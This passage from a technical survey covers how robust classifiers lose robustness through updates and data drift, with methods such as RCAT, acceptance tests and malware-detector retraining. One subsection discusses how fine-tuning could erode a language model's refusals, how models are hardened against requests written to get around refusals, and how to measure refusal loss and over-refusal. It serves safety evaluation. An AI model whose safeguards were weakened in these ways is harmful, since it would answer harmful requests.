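This figure is 30% for Yan's pair of standard networks. The same formula gives 15% to 36% for Angioni's ten replacements of robust CIFAR-10 models and 11% to 17% for four on ImageNet. These results show no sign of extra fragility, but the comparison is rough because Yan's group retrained one architecture, while Angioni's group replaced models with better ones. A fair test would make the same update to a standard model and a robust model of the same architecture.

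### Robustness-congruent adversarial training

Angioni and colleagues first tried Yan's method on robust models. They fine-tuned each replacement on unaltered images, with a penalty for departing from the old model's scores. Clean errors and clean negative flips fell, but robustness often fell sharply too. In one update, robust accuracy dropped from 59.35% to 15.95% and robust negative flips rose from 5.25% to 40.35%. Training a replacement to match a robust model's scores on unaltered images therefore does not reliably preserve robustness.

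The damage varied greatly between the models being fine-tuned. The network that lost 43 points in that update lost 15 to 32 points when it replaced other models. Carmon's network, whose original training included extra unlabelled images, lost only 4 to 6 points in each of four updates. The experiment doesn't explain this difference, but a developer cannot assume that one robust model will tolerate fine-tuning as well as another.

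Angioni's own method, robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT), applies the penalties to attacked images. It starts from the more robust replacement model and minimizes the worst case, over all allowed changes to each image, of

γ × L(y, f(x′)) + α × D(f(x′), f_new(x′)) + β × I_old(x′) × D(f(x′), f_old(x′))

The three terms have different purposes:

- The first is the usual adversarial loss on the attacked image x′.
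- The second keeps the network's scores close to those of the replacement model before this fine-tuning. D is half the squared distance between two sets of scores.
- The third keeps the scores close to the old model's, but only where the old model withstands the attack. I_old(x′) is 1 if the old model classifies x′ correctly and 0 otherwise.

The weights α, β and γ add up to 1. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning took 12 passes through 40,000 images with a single-step attack, and the developers chose the weights that gave the fewest flips on held-out images.

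The table gives the average change compared with simply installing the replacement model. Negative numbers are improvements. The ImageNet averages come from the results for individual updates and differ slightly from the averages in the paper's summary.

| Measure | CIFAR-10, 10 updates | ImageNet, 4 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | −1.62 points | −0.41 points |
| Clean negative flips | −1.00 points | −0.45 points |
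| Error under attack | +0.29 points | −1.41 points |
| Robust negative flips | −0.18 points | −0.57 points |

RCAT reduces robust negative flips only modestly. On CIFAR-10, the average reduction is smaller than the uncertainty in a single measurement (about 0.5 points), and robust flips increased in three of the ten updates. On ImageNet, they fell in all four updates, from 2.1–2.9% to 1.6–2.1%. Its clearest benefit is fewer clean errors and clean flips with little loss of robustness. For a robust model, RCAT is therefore far safer than Yan's method, but it is only slightly better than plain replacement at keeping protected inputs protected.

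The benefit lasted through four consecutive updates on ImageNet. In the last update, RCAT had 2.02% robust negative flips, compared with 27.22% for Yan's method.

Angioni and colleagues also prove that adding such a constraint does not slow learning. As the number of training examples n grows, the error still approaches the best achievable under the constraint at a rate of 1/√n. The proof assumes that the training data are independent of the old model, but the old models in the CIFAR-10 experiments were trained on the same dataset, so the guarantee does not strictly apply there. The guarantee also doesn't rule out flips, since even the best model under the constraint may have some.

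### An acceptance test for an update

A developer should decide before testing how many new failures an update may cause.

1. Choose test inputs that neither model has trained on, and add a separate set of inputs on which a new failure would be especially harmful.
2. Attack the old and new models separately, with the same budget and the same attacks. Use AutoAttack or a stronger adaptive attack.
3. Try every successful attack on the new model against the old model as well. If the old model also fails, the input was already vulnerable and is not a new loss.
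4. Count gains and losses separately for clean and robust predictions, and break the losses down by class.
5. Reject the update if clean or robust accuracy falls below its limit, if either kind of negative flip exceeds its limit, or if any new failure appears in the especially harmful set.

Without the third step, a weakness the old model already had would look new if an attack failed against that model by chance but succeeded against the new one.

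More test inputs allow stricter limits. In the example with 1,000 inputs, 40 losses imply a true rate of roughly 2.8% to 5.2%, so a limit of 4% would be hard to enforce. Using 10,000 inputs would narrow the range to about 3.6% to 4.4%. The net gain is 5 points, plus or minus about 2.2, so the new model is very probably more robust overall.

If the robust model fails the acceptance test, the developer can train several candidates with different random seeds, keep the one with the fewest losses, and confirm the result on fresh test inputs.

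### Language models

Fine-tuning raises a similar concern about language models trained to refuse harmful requests. If the new examples are all harmless, nothing in the fine-tuning loss rewards refusing harmful requests, so refusals could weaken unintentionally. Some developers also harden their models by training them on requests written to get around refusals. We can't infer from the image experiments whether a hardened language model would lose more of its refusals than an ordinary one, because language models differ from image models in their inputs, their training and the behaviour they have to keep.

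A direct comparison would be to fine-tune a hardened and an ordinary version of the same model on the same harmless data, and to measure how often each refuses plainly harmful, disguised harmful and harmless requests before and after. Plainly harmful requests give the fairest comparison, since both versions should refuse most of them at the start. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the refusal rate on these requests from 95% to 85% in the ordinary model and from 98% to 90% in the hardened one. The ordinary model has lost 10.5% of its refusals and the hardened one 8.2%, so hardening has not made the model more fragile in this respect.

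The third measurement is necessary because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the first two. Refusing harmless requests is the counterpart of lost clean accuracy, so the break-even formula also applies to it. If hardening raises refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 6% and refusals of disguised harmful requests from 50% to 90%, it reduces total errors when disguised harmful requests make up more than 4 / (4 + 40), or about 9%, of the two kinds of request combined. If answering a harmful request does a hundred times as much damage as refusing a harmless one, the threshold falls to about 0.1%.

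## Retraining a robust model as data change over time

Drift may force a developer to update a model every few months, and any update can weaken its robustness. Malware detection is the best-documented case because researchers know roughly when each program appeared. *LAMDA* (2025), which presents a collection of dated Android apps, attributes drift to changes in how developers write apps, updates to Android's programming interfaces and, above all, new tactics by malware authors. An Android update can also retire a permission that a detector uses to identify malware, as *Understanding Concept Drift with Deprecated Permissions in Android Malware Detection* (2025) points out.

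### Time-ordered evaluation

Splitting dated examples at random into training and test sets makes a detector look better than it will be in use, because the detector trains on examples newer than some of those it is tested on. Suppose a new malware family with 100 closely related variants appears in March. A random split puts about 80 of them in the training set and 20 in the test set, so the detector can recognize the test variants by their similarity to the training variants. A detector trained in February would have had no examples of the family.

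A time-ordered evaluation trains a detector only on apps from before a certain date and tests it on later ones, usually month by month. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) proposed rules for such tests in *TESSERACT*. In an extended version, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) applied the rules to 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018 and found that removing biases from the tests lowered the measured performance of well-known detectors by up to 50%.

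One of these biases is an unrealistic share of malware. Performance here usually means the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of malware that the detector catches). Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and raises false alarms on 2% of benign apps. If half of the test apps are malicious, its precision is 98% and its F1 score is 0.94. If 10% are malicious, which is closer to the true share on Android, the same detector's precision falls to 83% and its F1 score to 0.87. Benign and malicious apps should also come from the same period, or the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones.

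Kan's group summarizes decay in one number, the area under the curve of performance over time, scaled so that a perfect detector scores 1. Monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.8. Such scores depend on the choice of data. *Breaking Out from the Tesseract* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) found striking differences between two common Android datasets covering the same period.

### Whether robust detectors age faster

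The performance of standard detectors can decline quickly. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023), the F1 score of a detector trained on a year of data fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. In *Moirae* (2026), the accuracy of a detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92.46% in 2017 to 61.50% in 2021. That result comes from a paper that proposes a competing method, but *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark covering 12 years, also shows a clear long-term decline.

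Robust detectors do not seem to degrade faster than standard ones as data change. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared seven Android detectors with and without adversarial training. In the first month, the robust detectors had a lower average F1 score, 74.8 versus 80.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. Over three years without updates, however, they had a slightly higher summary score, 29.5 versus 26.7. Four of the seven detectors did better with adversarial training and three did worse.

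### Same-year tests, no updates and cumulative retraining

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) examines Android apps from 2008 to 2020 under three protocols:

1. Train and test on different apps from the same year.
2. Train on one year and test on later years without updating the detector.
3. Retrain on all the data collected so far, then test on later data.

The experiments use seven types of classifier, none of them adversarially trained, and compare two kinds of input. Static features record what an app declares, such as the permissions it requests, while dynamic features count the system calls it makes when it runs on an emulator or a real phone. The attack takes one gradient step on a simple stand-in model and changes four or five features per app on average.

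The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, except in the first column, which gives only an estimate of robust accuracy. The paper plots these same-year results instead of tabulating them, so the estimate is the robust accuracy without updates plus the reported drop.

| Features | Same year, robust (estimated) | No updates, clean / robust | Cumulative retraining, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
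| Static, emulator | 60% | 80.7% / 49.8% | 82.7% / 56.3% |
| Static, real phone | 69% | 86.1% / 59.6% | 87.4% / 61.5% |
| Dynamic, emulator | 91% | 74.3% / 72.8% | 60.5% / 57.2% |
| Dynamic, real phone | 94% | 78.2% / 77.3% | 69.3% / 66.6% |

Clean accuracy was also highest in the same-year tests. For dynamic features, it must have been close to the robust accuracy in the first column, because the attack hardly ever changed a prediction. Without updates, robust accuracy was about 10 points below the same-year level for static features and 17 to 18 points below for dynamic ones. For static features and early training years, robust accuracy often fell more steeply than clean accuracy, so the loss did not come only from additional errors on clean data.

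Cumulative retraining helped with static features but lowered clean accuracy by 9 to 14 points with dynamic ones. The paper suggests that outdated examples can make it harder to adapt to recent apps. This cannot be the whole explanation, because training on only the three most recent years gave 63.4% clean accuracy on the emulator data, well below the 74.3% without updates.

The paper measures lost robustness as the drop from the same-year level, which can make retraining look more effective than it is. On static features from real phones, retraining shrank the drop from 9.6 points to 1.4, but robust accuracy rose by only 1.9 points. The rest of the reduction came from the retrained detectors' lower same-year level.

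These comparisons are approximate. A fall from 80.7% clean accuracy to 49.8% robust accuracy means the attack reversed at least 38% of the correct answers, yet the reported success rate is 22%. The figures may be medians, which need not be consistent with each other. The attack also only changes lists of features and doesn't build working apps, so its success against a real detector could be quite different.

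### When to attack the old data during an update

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) adds adversarial training to AdvDA, a Windows malware detector that adapts to drift every month. AdvDA turns program files into images and classifies them with an 18-layer network. Each update uses 500 labelled files from the current month and labelled files from an earlier period, whose malware dates from March to May 2024. Training also makes the network's internal features similar for old and new files, so that it can apply what it learned from the old files to the new ones. The paper tests each updated detector on malware from the following month.

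Li's group trained against two kinds of attack. PGD makes small changes to the image's pixels, while a file attack changes the program without changing what it does. The table shows the share of detected malware that evades the detector under each attack, the share of unaltered malware the detector catches, and the time each update takes.

| Adversarial training | PGD at 2/255 | PGD at 8/255 | File attack | Clean malware caught | Hours |
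|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| PGD at 2/255, new data only | 28.6% | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% | 0.71 |
| PGD at 2/255, old and new data | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| File attack, new data only | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| File attack, old and new data | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Attacking the old data as well as the new during retraining is essential for defending against PGD. It reduces evasion at a perturbation size of 2/255 from 28.6% to 3.2% and lowers clean detection by less than 2 points. The same approach is counterproductive against the file attack, because evasion falls by only 1.9 points, while the detector catches less than half as much unaltered malware and each update takes 24 times as long.

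Li and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that resistance to small pixel changes carries over from old files to new ones, whereas each file modification is specific to one program. Their training procedure may also have contributed, because it replaced the features of the old malware with those of altered files, leaving the detector no clean examples of the old malware to learn from. Training on both the clean and altered files might have done less harm, but they did not test this.

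Robustness to one attack did not carry over to the other. PGD evaded every detector trained on the file attack, and training on PGD gave no consistent protection against the file attack. Detectors were also much less robust to the same attack with a larger budget. Those trained on old and new data with PGD at 2/255 missed 75.9% of the malware altered with PGD at 8/255. Training at 8/255 reduced this to 12.1%, but the detectors then caught only 57.5% of unaltered malware.

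The evasion rates may underestimate how often malware in general evades detection, because the tests attacked only files that all nine detectors in the study caught, which were probably the easiest to recognize. The benign files had no dates, so the study also does not cover drift in ordinary software.

Retraining a detector without adversarial examples can make it less robust, as ordinary fine-tuning does to image models. When McFadden's group retrained robust detectors each month on newly labelled clean apps, the three-year clean score rose from 29.5 to 47.9, but a fixed attacker's success rate also rose, from 0.1% to 19.4%. Including adversarial examples in every round gave a clean score of 49.0 and kept the attacker's success rate to 0.6%.

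### Forgetting in image classifiers

*Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (Mi, Tang and colleagues, 2023) allows a direct comparison of how much standard and robust image classifiers forget during updates. Its networks learned the CIFAR-10 classes in stages, training at each stage on the new classes and a small store of images from earlier ones. The table gives accuracy on all ten classes after the final stage.

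| Old images stored | Standard, clean | Robust, clean | Robust, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes trained at once | 91.81% | 79.33% | 50.93% |
| 5,120 | 83.34% | 61.88% | 27.28% |
| 200 | 48.80% | 28.18% | 17.86% |
| None | 19.66% | 19.34% | 15.65% |

The robust network is more fragile than the standard one when they learn classes in sequence with some stored images. With 5,120 stored images, the standard network keeps 91% of the clean accuracy it reaches when it learns all classes together, and the robust network keeps 78%. With 200 images, the standard network keeps 53% and the robust network keeps 36%. With no stored images, both networks forget almost everything except the last classes they learned.

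Mi and colleagues trace the extra forgetting to attacks on the new images. With cross-entropy loss, an update pushes down the score of each wrong class in proportion to the probability the network gives it. Suppose the network gives a new image a 10% probability of belonging to an old class, and an attack raises this to 40%. Training on the attacked image then pushes the old class's score down four times as hard. Over many images, this makes the network less likely to recognize the old class. Attacking only the stored images reduced forgetting, but it would presumably leave the new classes less protected.

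Learning new classes is harder than adapting to most drift. A malware detector, for example, keeps the same two classes, and its developer can often store all the old data. The forgetting was also much milder when the network was given the stage each image's class came from. In that setting, with 5,120 stored images, the standard network kept 99% of its clean accuracy and the robust one kept 96%.

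Other methods restrict the weight updates. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) found that updates for a new task tend to follow the directions that raise the old task's loss most steeply. *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (Ru, Cao and colleagues, 2024) removes the part of each update that would most disturb the network's behaviour on earlier data, which slows the loss of robustness. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) instead adds training steps based on adversarial changes, which usually raised robustness while clean performance stayed competitive or improved.

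### Monitoring drift and deciding when to retrain

Retraining at fixed intervals is simple, but it wastes computation when little has changed. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compares it with retraining only after a drift alarm. The alarms need no labels. One of them uses a boundary around most of the data and tracks the ratio of samples outside it to samples inside. If 50 of 1,000 samples are outside at first, the ratio is about 0.05. If 200 of a later 1,000 are outside, it is 0.25. A large enough change in the ratio triggers retraining.

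Retraining after alarms gave almost the same accuracy as retraining at fixed intervals but took far fewer rounds, and it gave much higher accuracy than never retraining. The experiments measured only clean accuracy, so they do not show whether such alarms also catch a loss of robustness.

An alarm that doesn't use labels can also miss a change in which features indicate malware. A permission that mostly malware used to request may become normal in benign apps, even if the overall share of apps requesting it stays the same. The developer therefore needs some labelled examples. A random sample of 400 apps with 10% malware contains only 40 malicious ones. If the detector catches 32 of them, its true detection rate could be from about 65% to 90%, so the developer may need a larger sample.

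Examples chosen for retraining are a poor substitute for this random sample. Chen and colleagues improved their detector by having analysts label the apps with its most uncertain predictions, but the detector will usually be less accurate on such apps than on apps in general.

### A maintenance schedule

No study has tested a complete maintenance schedule for robust models. The table combines the findings into such a schedule and marks where the developer has to rely on judgement.

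| Step | Action | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor inputs | Compare each month's inputs with the training data, without labels. | Evidence for clean accuracy only, from Berruz Chungata and colleagues |
| Monitor performance | Label a random sample, then measure clean and robust accuracy on it. | Evidence that both can fall; judgement on doing it monthly |
| Trigger retraining | Retrain after a drift alarm, a fall in either accuracy below its limit, or the discovery of a new attack. | Evidence for drift alarms; judgement for the other triggers and all limits |
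| Choose the data | Compare no update, recent data and all data so far on the latest labelled month. | Evidence that the best choice varies, from *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* |
| Train | Include both clean and adversarial examples in every round. | Evidence from McFadden and colleagues |
| Decide whether to attack old data | Try the update with and without attacks on the old examples. | Evidence that the answer depends on the attack, from Li and colleagues |
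| Refresh the test attack | Generate new attacks against each candidate, using every kind of change a real attacker could make. | Evidence that robustness does not carry over between attacks; judgement on which attacks to include |
| Accept or reject | Test on data from after the training period, and limit negative flips. | Evidence for time-ordered tests; judgement on the limits |

If the developer uses labelled data from June to choose between candidate models, the final test should use data from July. Waiting a month delays the update, so a developer facing an urgent attack may instead split the June data between choosing and testing, and accept a less realistic test. The developer should also use only June labels that analysts could have supplied by the time of training.

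The refreshed attacks should include budgets larger than the one used in training, because Li's detectors lost most of their robustness when the attack budget grew from 2/255 to 8/255. The evaluation should also include one kind of attack kept out of training, to measure resistance to unfamiliar attacks, and a fixed set of old successful attacks, to detect weaknesses that return.

If an attack never succeeds, the developer should check the attack before counting the model as robust. In the Android study, a second attack had a 0% success rate, but rounding its output to valid feature values had removed all of its changes to the static features. The developer should record how many features still differ after rounding, and replace or adjust the attack if almost none do.
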